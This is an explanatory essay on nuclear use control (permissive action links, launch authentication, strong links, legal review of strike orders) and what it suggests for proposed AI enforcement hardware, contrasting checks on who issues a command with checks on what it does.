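# Checking who gives a command and checking what it does: nuclear use control and AI enforcement hardware

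## What a permissive action link is, and two questions to ask of any command

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the correct code. The United States developed the first PALs in 1960, ordered them for its weapons in Europe in 1962, and still uses them. The lock checks whether the person trying to arm the weapon has the code, which only a proper order should supply. It cannot check whether using the weapon would be lawful or wise. That limit is now relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers have proposed hardware to restrain AI systems. Some of it would check who has permission to run a chip, and some would check what the AI system is about to do.

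The lock was a response to a custody problem. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons on its NATO allies' aircraft in Europe, which were ready to take off at short notice. The weapons were supposed to stay under American control, but in practice that control could depend on one soldier. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior staff member at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with members of Congress. At one base he found German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear weapons. As Burr (2014) retells it, Agnew asked the young American guard what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The guard was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

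Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* gives a slightly different version, in which the guard is 18, has a carbine, and says he would shoot the pilot. Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. Agnew was recalling this many years later, so the details may be inaccurate. In both versions, little stood between an allied pilot and a working nuclear weapon, and the inspectors judged the arrangement "inadequate and possibly illegal".

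Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of a US weapon outside its nuclear core, had already developed an early form of a technical remedy, the PAL, in 1960. Agnew pressed for coded locks in a 1961 memo. The locks were attractive because an ally could keep the bomb on its aircraft but could not use it without a code held by the Americans. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified government papers, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were worried enough to stop sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

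Kennedy gave the order on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It covered every nuclear weapon held by NATO commands or on its way to them, for both American and allied forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options a week earlier, and Kennedy chose the broadest. It was expected to cost about $23 million in total, with installation finishing in August 1964.

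Wiesner's covering memo is worth reading closely, because in it he asked what the lock was for. He listed four possible aims, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- to guard against an individual psychotic;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- to make sure that nobody who seized a weapon by force could use it.

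He thought the equipment then available would give "probably decisive protection" against the lone psychotic and would deter unauthorized use by troops. The equipment could not fully secure a stolen weapon. All four aims concern the person trying to use the weapon, not the target or the reason for the strike.

Historians of the device disagree about which aim mattered most. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argued that PALs defended against the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. That seems too strong, because Wiesner put the psychotic individual first and named "our own" forces in his third aim. Capture and allied custody were clearly pressing worries too, and they were easier to explain to Congress.

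*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, now defines a PAL as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination. Who holds the code is a separate decision. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field. The weapons would then be just as ready and as loosely controlled as they were before the locks were installed.

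### Always, never, and what counts as "otherwise"

Nuclear planners require a weapon to always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) gives the two standard examples. A leader who authorizes commanders in advance to decide on nuclear use can respond faster to an attack, but an unwanted launch becomes more likely because fewer people have to approve it. Close political oversight reduces that danger, but an enemy may then destroy the weapons or kill the leader before any order goes out.

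A PAL favors "never". Wiesner did not expect the hardware itself to make the weapons less reliable, but he accepted that a weapon would not work if its combination failed to arrive from headquarters. He called this a problem of communication and management, which could be very simple or very complex depending on who held the combinations.

Here, "otherwise" covers two kinds of unwanted use. Arceneaux distinguishes accidental use, which results from mishandling or poor design, from unauthorized use, in which the people holding a weapon fire it without approval from political leaders. Feaver and Geers make the same distinction in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, writing that the weapons must never go off "accidentally or without proper authorization". Engineers deal with accidents through other components, including devices that sense whether the weapon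 is on a normal flight to a target. For deliberate use, the test is whether it was authorized.

Official definitions follow this pattern, and an official could apply each of the following without knowing what the weapon was aimed at. The Department of Defense handbook requires a weapon to detonate when the President authorizes it and never for any other reason. Under *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), a directive last amended in 2022, the President is the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, and the services must prevent any deliberate arming or launch except under emergency war orders or when "directed by competent authority". The Department of Energy, which designs and produces the weapons, has its own glossary. Its term *Deliberate Unauthorized Use (DUU)* covers, among other things, malevolent acts that lead to a detonation without authorization from the National Command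 Authorities, the formal name for the top of the chain of command. Its term *Unauthorized Act* means any action that proper authority has not approved.

Some evidence points the other way. Burr, describing a documentary film that Sandia made about its safety work, sums up the aim as weapons that never detonate "unlawfully, negligently, or accidentally". The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy, too, wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to NATO allies "actually conformed to law". But Kennedy's question and Wiesner's aim of meeting the legal requirements of US control were both about who controlled the weapons. The law they had in mind was a rule about authority, and neither man was asking for a lock that would check the target.

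### Authority and compliance

Any dangerous command raises two questions. The first is whether the right person gave it, and the second is whether the commanded act meets a rule, regardless of who gave it. An authority check tests the first, and a compliance check tests the second. The answers are independent, so there are four possible cases.

In the nuclear examples below, the rule is the law of armed conflict, the international rules on the conduct of war. Among other things, it forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. The examples assume, as US military planners do, that some nuclear strikes could comply with it. In the AI examples, the rule is a written limit on what the system may do.

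| Right person? | Act meets the rule? | Nuclear example | AI example | Result of an authority check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The President orders a strike on a remote missile base, and the strike is lawful | A licensed company runs a model on a permitted task | Goes ahead |
| Yes | No | The President orders a strike on a city in order to kill its civilians | The same company tells its model to break into a hospital's network | Goes ahead |
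| No | Yes | A commander cut off from headquarters fires at an invading tank column that the President could lawfully have struck | A thief runs a harmless translation program on stolen chips | Stopped |
| No | No | A pilot takes off without orders and bombs a city | A thief uses stolen chips to break into a hospital's network | Stopped |

A PAL stops the two cases that lack authority but not the two that have it. A pure compliance check would stop the attacks on civilians by the President and the pilot, but would let the cut-off commander fire. The provable contracts that some researchers propose for AI are an attempt to build a compliance check. Secure hardware would permit an action only after checking it against a formal specification.

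One of the main purposes of the locks was to stop the cut-off commander. NATO placed short-range nuclear weapons near the West German border, where a Soviet-led invasion could quickly overrun them, and Bellovin notes the fear that a junior officer would use one out of desperation. A textbook chapter, *Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the temptation as the thought "if only they knew in Washington how bad things were here". The lock stops the strike even if the officer is right about the military situation and the strike would be lawful, because the decision belongs to someone else.

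The table makes the lock look better than it is in one respect. A PAL checks for a code, which is evidence of authority only as long as nobody without authority has it. President Eisenhower's instructions of the late 1950s show how someone could have the means to order a launch without the authority. They let commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh presidential decision if an emergency left no time to get one. As Feaver and Geers point out, such an arrangement works only if the commander already has everything needed to issue a valid order, with no coded lock in the way. That commander could therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Authentication, a separate part of the launch procedure, checks whether a message really comes from the President.

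Even perfect checks on authority and law could let through an unwise use of nuclear weapons. Public argument about nuclear control tends to mix together the complaints that a use would be unauthorized, unlawful, or unwise. A use is unauthorized if the person ordering it had no right to. It is unlawful, in the sense used here, if the attack itself breaks the law of armed conflict. It is unwise if it is a bad idea, even if it is legal. Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike on a warship far out at sea, with no civilians anywhere near. The president has the authority to give the order, and the attack might well be lawful, but it could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

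Gronlund and Wright, in *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use — but Need More*, make the same distinction about current US policy. The attack options prepared in advance for the President are nominally legal, they write, but only in specified circumstances, so an option's legality can change from one day to the next. They expect that the Pentagon would refuse to carry out a sudden order until it had judged the attack legal. They still worry that a legal attack could be unwise and that one person can order it, so they propose requiring the consent of additional officials. This stricter authority check is probably the natural response to the problem of wisdom, because nobody has a written rule that separates wise nuclear strikes from foolish ones.

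### The "00000000" story

Many people know of PALs only through the claim that the secret code for America's nuclear missiles was eight zeros. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) is a typical account. In this account, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had PALs fitted to the Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which resented him, set the codes to 00000000 almost as soon as he left office.

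The story gets the device wrong. Minuteman is a land-based missile that crews launch from underground control centers, and the zeros were on a panel in those centers. A PAL is part of the weapon itself, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled the missile that carries it. Bellovin objected to the confusion as early as 2004. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) also distinguishes the two, listing PALs among the features of the warhead and placing the coded inputs for launching land-based missiles in a separate "Positive Enable System". Kennedy's 1962 order did not apply to Minuteman either, because it covered weapons for NATO commands. According to the archive summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still putting off a decision on such devices for Minuteman more than a year later. The confusion is understandable,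 since the officials themselves spoke of a "permissive link" for the missile.

Whether the zeros were real is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, made the claim in a 2004 essay. After it spread in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

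Blair (2015) replied by citing the unclassified Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, which shows a panel with eight numbered wheels, with instructions for crews to keep them at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. That year the command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, which weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. To compensate, it removed the enable code from the control centers and installed new panels. The March 1978 checklist is the first to include an instruction to insert an unlock code.

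On this evidence, Blair's account is more convincing than the Air Force's denial. The most charitable reading of the denial is that the zeros were the resting position of an unused panel, and so not really a "code". Blair's own wording leaves some room for that, since in a 2014 e-mail to Burr he complained of "the lack of locking codes on Minuteman missiles until 1977". On either reading, a crew before 1977 needed no secret number from outside to enable its missiles. Afterward, the crew had to receive the number in the Emergency Action Message, the short encrypted message that carries a launch order to the forces.

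## What the machinery of a nuclear launch checks

A US nuclear order travels from the president to a command center, then to the launch crews, and then to the weapon. At each stage a person or a device compares two things, usually codes, and the order should go no further unless they match. The details are secret, but public accounts, which rest on former officials' recollections and a few released documents, agree on the outline.

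### From the president to the launch crews

The president orders a nuclear strike by choosing a strike option and contacting the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, not by pressing a button. A military officer who stays close to the president carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of options that planners have prepared and military lawyers have reviewed. The president can also ask for a new option if there is time. If an attack has destroyed the command center, an airborne command post can take over.

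The duty officer at the center has to establish who is calling. The officer reads out a challenge code, and the president replies with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) cites a report that the reply is often just two letters in the military alphabet, such as "Delta-Echo". If it matches the reply the center expects, the officer accepts the caller as the president. Two letters allow only 676 combinations, so an impostor with one guess would have a small chance of passing this test. The officer would presumably also notice an unfamiliar voice or the wrong telephone line.

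A match shows only that the caller has the code on the card. Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* how presidents have been separated from their cards. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. He still had the authority to order a nuclear strike, but without the card he lacked the normal means of proving it. Someone who found the card could not have used it to launch anything directly, because the president's so-called "nuclear codes" only identify the president. The codes that unlock weapons are kept elsewhere.

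Accounts differ on whether anyone besides the duty officer has to confirm the order. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* says the secretary of defense or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. William Perry, Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, has said that the order can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it. In both accounts, the official's formal task is to confirm who gave the order.

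A confirmed order is not necessarily a legal one, though the two are easy to confuse. Lewis and Tertrais quote a 2016 fact sheet from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. It treated the secretary's confirmation of the source as enough to "establish the legality of the order". The 2017 version was vaguer. In the current edition, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a "decision conference" authenticates the order, and legality depends separately on whether the strike meets the law of armed conflict.

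Once the command center has confirmed the caller's identity, it turns the order into an Emergency Action Message. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, and codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons. It has no room to explain why the president wants the strike. Knight-Boyle estimates that the center could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision.

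The launch crews receive the message seconds later. Each crew takes a sealed authenticator card, much like the president's, from a locked safe, and at least two people compare its codes with those in the message. A match shows that the message came from someone with the right codes, which should mean the command center or one of its backups. The crew does not speak to the president and cannot repeat the identity check. If the duty officer had accepted an impostor, the codes would still match.

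### Counting votes

The next steps depend on the weapon. Land-based Minuteman missiles are organized in squadrons of 50, and each squadron has five launch crews of two officers. A crew that accepts the message enters the plan number into its computer to give the missiles their targets, and unlocks the missiles with codes from the message. At the appointed time, both officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so four officers can launch the missiles even if the other six refuse.

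The key-turning rule and the two-vote rule both count actions. The first requires two key turns at the same moment, which stops one officer from acting alone, and the second normally requires votes from two crews, which stops one crew from acting alone. Because only two of the squadron's five crews normally need to vote, the squadron can still launch after an attack has killed some crews or cut them off. For the same reason, the other crews can easily override a refusal. A crew that refuses on grounds of conscience affects the count in the same way as a dead crew, since neither casts a vote.

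Whether objecting officers could block an unlawful launch depends more on how they are spread across crews than on how many object. Six objectors who fill three crews leave two crews able to vote, which is enough to launch the missiles, while four objectors in four different crews leave only one, which is not normally enough. Even then, the launch could still go ahead. Lewis and Tertrais note that in some circumstances a single crew can launch up to 50 missiles, and Knight-Boyle adds that an aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles if the ground centers are out of action.

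Submarines rely on cooperation within one crew. The captain and the executive officer each enter their own combination to open a double safe, which holds an authenticator card and the key for firing the missiles. The launch then takes four people: the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers. The submarine's missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives, while land-based missiles could be ready in as little as two minutes, and neither type can be called back after launch.

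US Strategic Command, which is responsible for these forces, measures the crews' performance. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes a 2020 instruction on testing that includes a measure of how reliable command and control procedures are. This is the chance that a genuine launch message reaches the crews and that they then do everything required "to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". A crew that stopped to ask what was at the target would presumably lower the score, even if it had good reasons.

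### Authorizing a launch and enabling a weapon

The message to the crews shows that somebody entitled to order a launch has done so. It also supplies the codes that make the launch physically possible. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of nuclear weapons, described these as separate protections in his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Authentication, he wrote, shows that an order comes from the national command authority "and not some rogue element", while the PAL keeps the weapon itself inert. Lewis and Tertrais call the codes that give a person grounds to obey "authenticating" and the codes that operate a lock "enabling".

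The enabling step is again a comparison, and a match shows only that somebody has supplied the right code. On a Minuteman missile, the crew's code must match the one that the launch equipment requires. In a weapon with a PAL, the entered code must match the one the lock is set to accept. *Nuclear Command and Control* traces the growth of PAL codes from four digits to twelve, which raises the number of possible codes from ten thousand to a trillion. Some PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries, so a thief cannot try every code.

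Having a weapon, being able to use it, and being allowed to use it are therefore three different things. Coded locks, as Feaver and Geers put it, "separate possession from usability". According to Lewis and Tertrais, the submarine force was the last US force to receive devices that prevented a launch without a coded order from outside, and it got them only around 1997. Before then, a submarine crew acting together could have launched without authorization. Procedure and the number of people who would have had to agree prevented this. The opposite failure is also possible, where a commander receives a genuine order but cannot carry it out because the unlock code never arrived.

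The defense website War on the Rocks describes a limited nuclear war in which the president authorizes one strike and a contingency plan at the same time. Crews would receive unlock codes for the first strike and for selected additional strikes, with instructions that might say whether they needed further authorization before using the additional codes. Later orders would be presumed to follow the president's guidance, and the president would not have to authenticate again. The lock could not stop people who had the codes from carrying out the later strikes, so control would depend on whether they read their instructions correctly.

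In his testimony, Feaver calls the lock "hardware", the rules about who holds the codes "software", and the people "wetware", and ranks them in rising order of importance. He also warns that tighter control from above can drive subordinates to find workarounds so that they can still do their jobs, and that their superiors may not know. The idle code panels on Minuteman before 1977 look like a plausible example.

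Designers can split a code so that no single person has it. The mathematics, called secret sharing, dates from 1979. In the simplest version, the unlock code is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each keyholder receives a different point on the line. Any two keyholders can draw the line through their points and find the code. One keyholder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point can run in any direction. *Nuclear Command and Control* extends the idea to a rule under which two cabinet ministers could arm a weapon, or three generals, or one minister and two generals. Each minister receives a point on a line, as before, and each general receives a point on a plane that contains that line. Three generals, or one minister and two generals, have the three points needed to fix the plane, which crosses the axis at the code.

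Such a scheme can express elaborate rules about who must agree. It cannot express anything about what they are agreeing to.

### Why a lawful order and an unlawful order both pass

One can write the comparison that authenticates an order as a short formal rule. Let *m* be the message, *s* the authenticator that comes with it, and *k* a secret that the sender and the receiver share. The sender computes *s* from *m* and *k* by a fixed method *T*. The receiver, or verifier, then applies this test:

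> Accept (*m*, *s*) if *s* = *T*(*k*, *m*). Otherwise reject.

In a good system, nobody without the secret *k* can produce a valid authenticator *s* except by a very lucky guess, and an authenticator for one message does not work for another. A valid authenticator therefore establishes the message's origin (someone with the secret sent it) and its integrity (nobody altered it on the way). A printed card in a safe is cruder but serves the same purpose.

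*Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example in which an order is a three-digit number. Even numbers mean "Attack Russia", odd numbers mean "Attack China", and a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The sender and receiver keep the number 12 and the meanings of odd and even secret. Only 012, 349 and 686 pass the check, so an enemy who knows the general scheme but not the secrets has about a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order. The code is much weaker against tampering. An enemy who intercepts 012 and guesses its meaning can add 337 to get 349, which the receiver would accept as a genuine order to attack China.

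Suppose the enemy does not interfere, and the same arithmetic is used for two different orders. Even numbers now mean a strike on a remote missile base that is firing on American forces, and odd numbers mean a strike on an army headquarters outside a small town. Lawyers correctly approved both plans a year ago. Since then, the headquarters has moved away and 30,000 refugees have camped on the site. The president knows this and considers two orders, one to strike the base and one to strike the camp in order to kill the refugees.

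| Step | Order to strike the missile base | Order to strike the refugee camp |
|---|---|---|
| President's reply to the challenge | "Delta-Echo", as expected | "Delta-Echo", as expected |
| Message to the crews | 686 | 349 |
| Crews' authentication | Remainder 12, a match | Remainder 12, a match |
| Votes to launch | Two crews turn their keys | Two crews turn their keys |
| Unlock code | Matches the lock | Matches the lock |
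| Law of armed conflict | Complies | Violates it |

In the right-hand column, the caller is the president, the message arrives unaltered, and the crews have the correct codes. The only legal difference between the orders is in the last row, and no step in the chain produces the information in that row.

A better code would not help, because whether an order is lawful depends on the state of the world as well as the message. Lawfulness is some function *L*(*m*, *w*), where *w* is the state of the world, including who is at the target and what military gain the attacker expects. The verifier has *m*, *s* and *k* but not *w*. A year ago 349 stood for a lawful strike, and now it stands for an unlawful one. The verifier must give the same answer on both dates because its inputs have not changed. A real system would change its secrets in the meantime, but a president with the current ones could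 produce a valid order on either date.

Planners can keep out some unlawful orders by leaving any plan that lawyers reject out of the book of attack options, so that it never gets a number. But lawyers and planners do this work beforehand, using the facts they have at the time. The president can also ask for an option that is not in the book.

Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, has written that members of the military are supposed to obey an order only if it is legal and comes from competent authority. The authentication chain checks only where the order came from. Kehler (2017) described the system to the Senate as enabling authorized use while preventing "unauthorized, accidental, or inadvertent use". That list does not include unlawful use, although it may overlap with the others. Knight-Boyle writes that preventing illegal use depends on people following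 law and procedure and being willing to stand up to a president. Preventing a launch based on a false warning of attack also depends on people, because the president's order would still authenticate.

This matches what the designers were trying to do. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher notes that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes at missile silos, on submarines or aboard bombers, whereas current proposals are more concerned with an unwise first strike by the president. Authentication codes were not designed to prevent such a strike, so it would be unreasonable to fault them for not doing so. However well they work, they offer no reassurance about the person entitled to use them.

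### Checks on intent and surroundings

The machinery checks more than authority. *Nuclear Command and Control* summarizes the US rule for detonation as "authorization, environment, intent". The president or a lawful successor must have authorized the weapon's use. The weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of a real attack. And the officer in command of the aircraft, ship or other unit must have unambiguously commanded its use. The environment and intent tests exist mainly to prevent accidents.

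An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until it senses the physical conditions of a normal delivery. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration at launch, a period of free fall, and then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. An artillery shell must experience an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. Feaver also lists spin and change of altitude, and says that the weapon must experience the conditions in the exact sequence. The device therefore keeps a warhead from arming if it falls off a truck. It also hinders a thief, who would need to steal the missile as well as the warhead or imitate the missile's flight.

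Gravity bombs are a harder case, because a bomb that falls from a damaged aircraft moves much like one that a crew drops on purpose. In 1961 a B-52 crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its two hydrogen bombs. Engineers also could not rely on the switches that crews used to ready weapons. Between 1961 and 1981, 25 of these switches operated when they should not have, because of equipment faults or human error. Tests also showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards could let electricity reach a weapon's charging circuits unpredictably.

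Engineers therefore wanted a sign of human intent that an accident would almost never produce. Sandia's report *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* defines the purpose of this sign, the unique signal, as "an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate". The signal is typically a sequence of 24 events, each with one of two possible values. One published example begins A, B, B, B, B, A, A, A and contains twelve of each value in an irregular order. A stuck switch would send a constant signal, and a vibrating contact might send a regular one, but neither is likely to send that sequence.

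The component that receives the signal compares each event with the pattern built into it. In modern designs, one wrong event locks the mechanism. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of 24 events, but that figure is only a rough guide to safety because electrical faults do not produce every sequence with equal probability. Engineers concluded that typing 24 separate events was too unreliable and that a shorter entry on an ordinary keypad was not safe enough. They suggested that the operator insert a physical object that carries the whole pattern, such as a memory chip or a bar code.

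The unique signal is usually not secret. It only has to be something that fire, lightning or a crash would not generate, whereas a PAL code has to be something that an intelligent enemy cannot obtain. The signal therefore shows that somebody deliberately operated the input device, or that an extraordinarily unlikely failure occurred. It does not show whether that person was a submarine captain or a saboteur with the right equipment, since either could intend a detonation.

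### The arithmetic of two strong links

The signal goes to a strong link, a tough switch that isolates the parts of the weapon needed for detonation from stray electrical energy. Designers enclose those parts in a barrier with strong links at its openings. They also include weak links, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, so that in a fire the weapon should stop working before the strong links fail. A modern weapon has two strong links, and both must close before it can arm. One closes in response to a specific input from the operator, and the other in response to an environmental input that corresponds to an appropriate flight.

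The requirement is that the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident be less than one in a million. Analysis and testing give engineers confidence that one strong link will fail to isolate the weapon less than once in a thousand such accidents. Nobody can crash a million weapons to test the full requirement directly, so the engineers use two links and multiply:

> 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

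The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. In general, the chance that links A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. Suppose a fire that defeats A also defeats B one time in ten. The combined figure is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the requirement. If the same fire always defeats both, the second link adds nothing, even though each link could still pass its own test at one in a thousand.

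So most of the safety claim depends on the assumption that the two links are independent. To justify this assumption, engineers can give the links different shapes and materials, operate them with different forms of energy, separate their functions in time, and assign them to different design teams. These measures make it less likely that one accident or design mistake will defeat both links. Engineers still cannot prove that the links share no weakness, because their analysis cannot include a cause that nobody has thought of.

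Multiplying people's individual error rates can badly underestimate the chance that they all miss the same error. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives an example of the calculation: if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking separately should all miss it only once in 100,000 times. In 2007, however, an aircraft flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana with six cruise missiles that were supposed to carry dummy warheads but carried live ones. The handlers used an out-of-date schedule. One ground crew moved the missiles before the inspection was finished, and another did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown what was inside. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control center checked them. The navigator inspected only the wing with the harmless missiles.

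The weapons were missing for 36 hours, including nine hours on a runway in Louisiana without guards. The five checks were not independent, because people took less care when they expected somebody else to catch any mistake. The airmen had also replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. Complacency does not affect strong links, which is an advantage of hardware. But strong links can share a material defect or a faulty assumption about how hot a fire will get, and then their probabilities of failure also cannot be multiplied as if they were independent.

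The one-in-a-million figure also applies only to accidents. When a crew carries out an order, the operator's input closes one strong link and the flight closes the other, as designed. The weapon must then detonate with near certainty to meet the "always" half of the always/never rule. The safety devices give no protection against a deliberate, authorized and properly executed strike on civilians.

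### What a sensor can and cannot settle

Nuclear hardware checks more than codes. An environmental sensing device detects the physical conditions of the weapon's flight, and a valid order cannot substitute for them. If the president orders a strike but the warhead never leaves its storage rack, the sensor should keep it from arming. In that narrow sense, the device checks compliance with a rule that the weapon must go through a certain sequence of motions.

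The rule is simple enough for engineers to build this check. A small instrument inside the weapon can measure acceleration, and the designers know the acceptable range years ahead because it is the same for every proper use of that weapon. They have to do without a measurement when they cannot find a suitable one, as with atomic demolition munitions, which were small nuclear charges that soldiers would carry to a target and set off with a timer. Being carried by a soldier is not a distinctive physical event, and *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a special container took the place of the environmental test.

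Lawfulness is much harder to sense. The target may be thousands of miles from the launch site, and the number of civilians near it can change within hours. The expected military advantage depends on the enemy's plans and the course of the war. The law then requires judging whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. A warhead goes through the same acceleration, free fall and deceleration whether it is headed for a missile silo or a city. The sensor has to accept both flights, since rejecting a normal flight would make the weapon unreliable.

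Designers could in principle go somewhat further and build a weapon that measures its position and would not arm outside a list of approved coordinates. That would be a stronger compliance check than any described above, and it would stop a strike on a city that was not on the list, even if the president had ordered it. It would not have stopped the strike on the refugee camp, because the coordinates were on the list and were still correct.

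## How people judge whether a nuclear order is lawful

People have to judge whether an order complies with the law of armed conflict, because no device in the launch chain checks this. They are supposed to do so at two times. Lawyers review strike options before a crisis, when they have plenty of time but have to guess at the circumstances. When an order arrives, senior officers have a duty to refuse it if it is unlawful, and although they can see the circumstances by then, they may have only minutes to decide.

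### Approving strikes in advance

The options in the president's book start from the president's written guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The Pentagon turns this into more detailed instructions, and planners then choose targets and assign weapons to them. Knight-Boyle reports that lawyers take part throughout to make sure that each option complies with the law of armed conflict. That law prohibits targeting civilians (distinction) and causing them excessive harm (proportionality), and it requires that an attack serve a legitimate military purpose (necessity).

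The book therefore works much like a list of approved actions. Computer administrators use such lists to let a machine run only programs they have already vetted. They do the slow work beforehand, so the machine only has to confirm that a program is on the list.

The fullest public discussion of how people judge whether a nuclear order is lawful is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a November 2017 hearing. Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the senators that if sensors showed an attack under way, commanders would turn to "a playbook" that had already passed legal review.

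Planners keep the options up to date. Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of an option against Russian missile silos. Planners remove any silos that Russia dismantles under an arms control agreement and may add new ones that it builds.

A strike can be unlawful even if its target list is up to date. Suppose lawyers approve an option to destroy 50 silos on the assumption that Russia is about to launch the missiles inside them, and the president orders it when there is no crisis. All 50 silos are still there and are still military targets, but nothing has made the strike necessary. The lawyers judged that the strike would be lawful if Russia were about to launch, and the president's order contains no evidence of an imminent launch.

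After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing whether there would be any legal review if the president picked a prepared option. Kehler replied that every option goes through legal review. He added that more legal discussion "would be appropriate" if the real scenario was "completely different" from those the planners had considered. This is a fairly weak assurance, because he did not say more discussion would be required, and a real crisis is more likely to differ somewhat from the planners' assumptions than to differ completely.

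### Writing a new option in a crisis

If nothing in the book fits, the president can ask Strategic Command for a new option, a process known as adaptive planning. Lawyers and planning teams at Strategic Command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff would review the option before it reached the president. Weaver says this review is faster than the normal one. Planners could put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but they would not have time to design one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers would still have to review it.

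The new option has a legal advantage over an old one because its reviewers know what the crisis is and can judge whether this strike is necessary now, not just whether such a strike could ever be. But the president would want their answer soon, and few people would have had time to check the intelligence. The largest strikes would almost certainly come from the book, so the options that could kill the most people would also rest on the oldest assumptions.

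It is unclear how much practice officers get at this kind of judgment. At the hearing, Senator Todd Young said he knew of no training in applying the legal principles to different contingencies. Kehler answered that everyone in uniform trains on the law of armed conflict. He later told Knight-Boyle that as commander he had occasionally run his staff through scenarios outside the planning guidance. That sounds closer to what Young wanted, although Kehler said the purpose was to learn to deal with surprise.

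### The duty to refuse and the presumption of lawfulness

Members of the US military must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. An officer who disobeys a lawful order faces dishonorable discharge, loss of pay and up to five years of confinement in peacetime, and possibly death in wartime. Robert Eatinger, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, explains in The Cipher Brief that, with few exceptions, sincerely believing an order was unlawful is no defense if it was in fact lawful.

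When a subordinate doubts that an order is lawful, obeying is much safer than disobeying. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a subordinate may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and such an order is "disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Eatinger adds that it does not protect an officer who knows that the order is unlawful. An order to go into a village and kill all the civilians, Senator Marco Rubio's example at the hearing, is easy to judge.

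Eatinger then considers a much harder case, in which the president orders a nuclear attack on a hostile dictatorship that has a few nuclear weapons and is testing missiles that could reach the United States. The country has not attacked and shows no sign of preparing to, and Congress has not authorized force. Since the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, one could argue that the president has no more right to give this order than "the local grocer". Government lawyers have long taken a broader view of the president's powers, and the courts have not settled the question. Eatinger thinks it unlikely that any officer would refuse the order because Congress had not authorized the attack.

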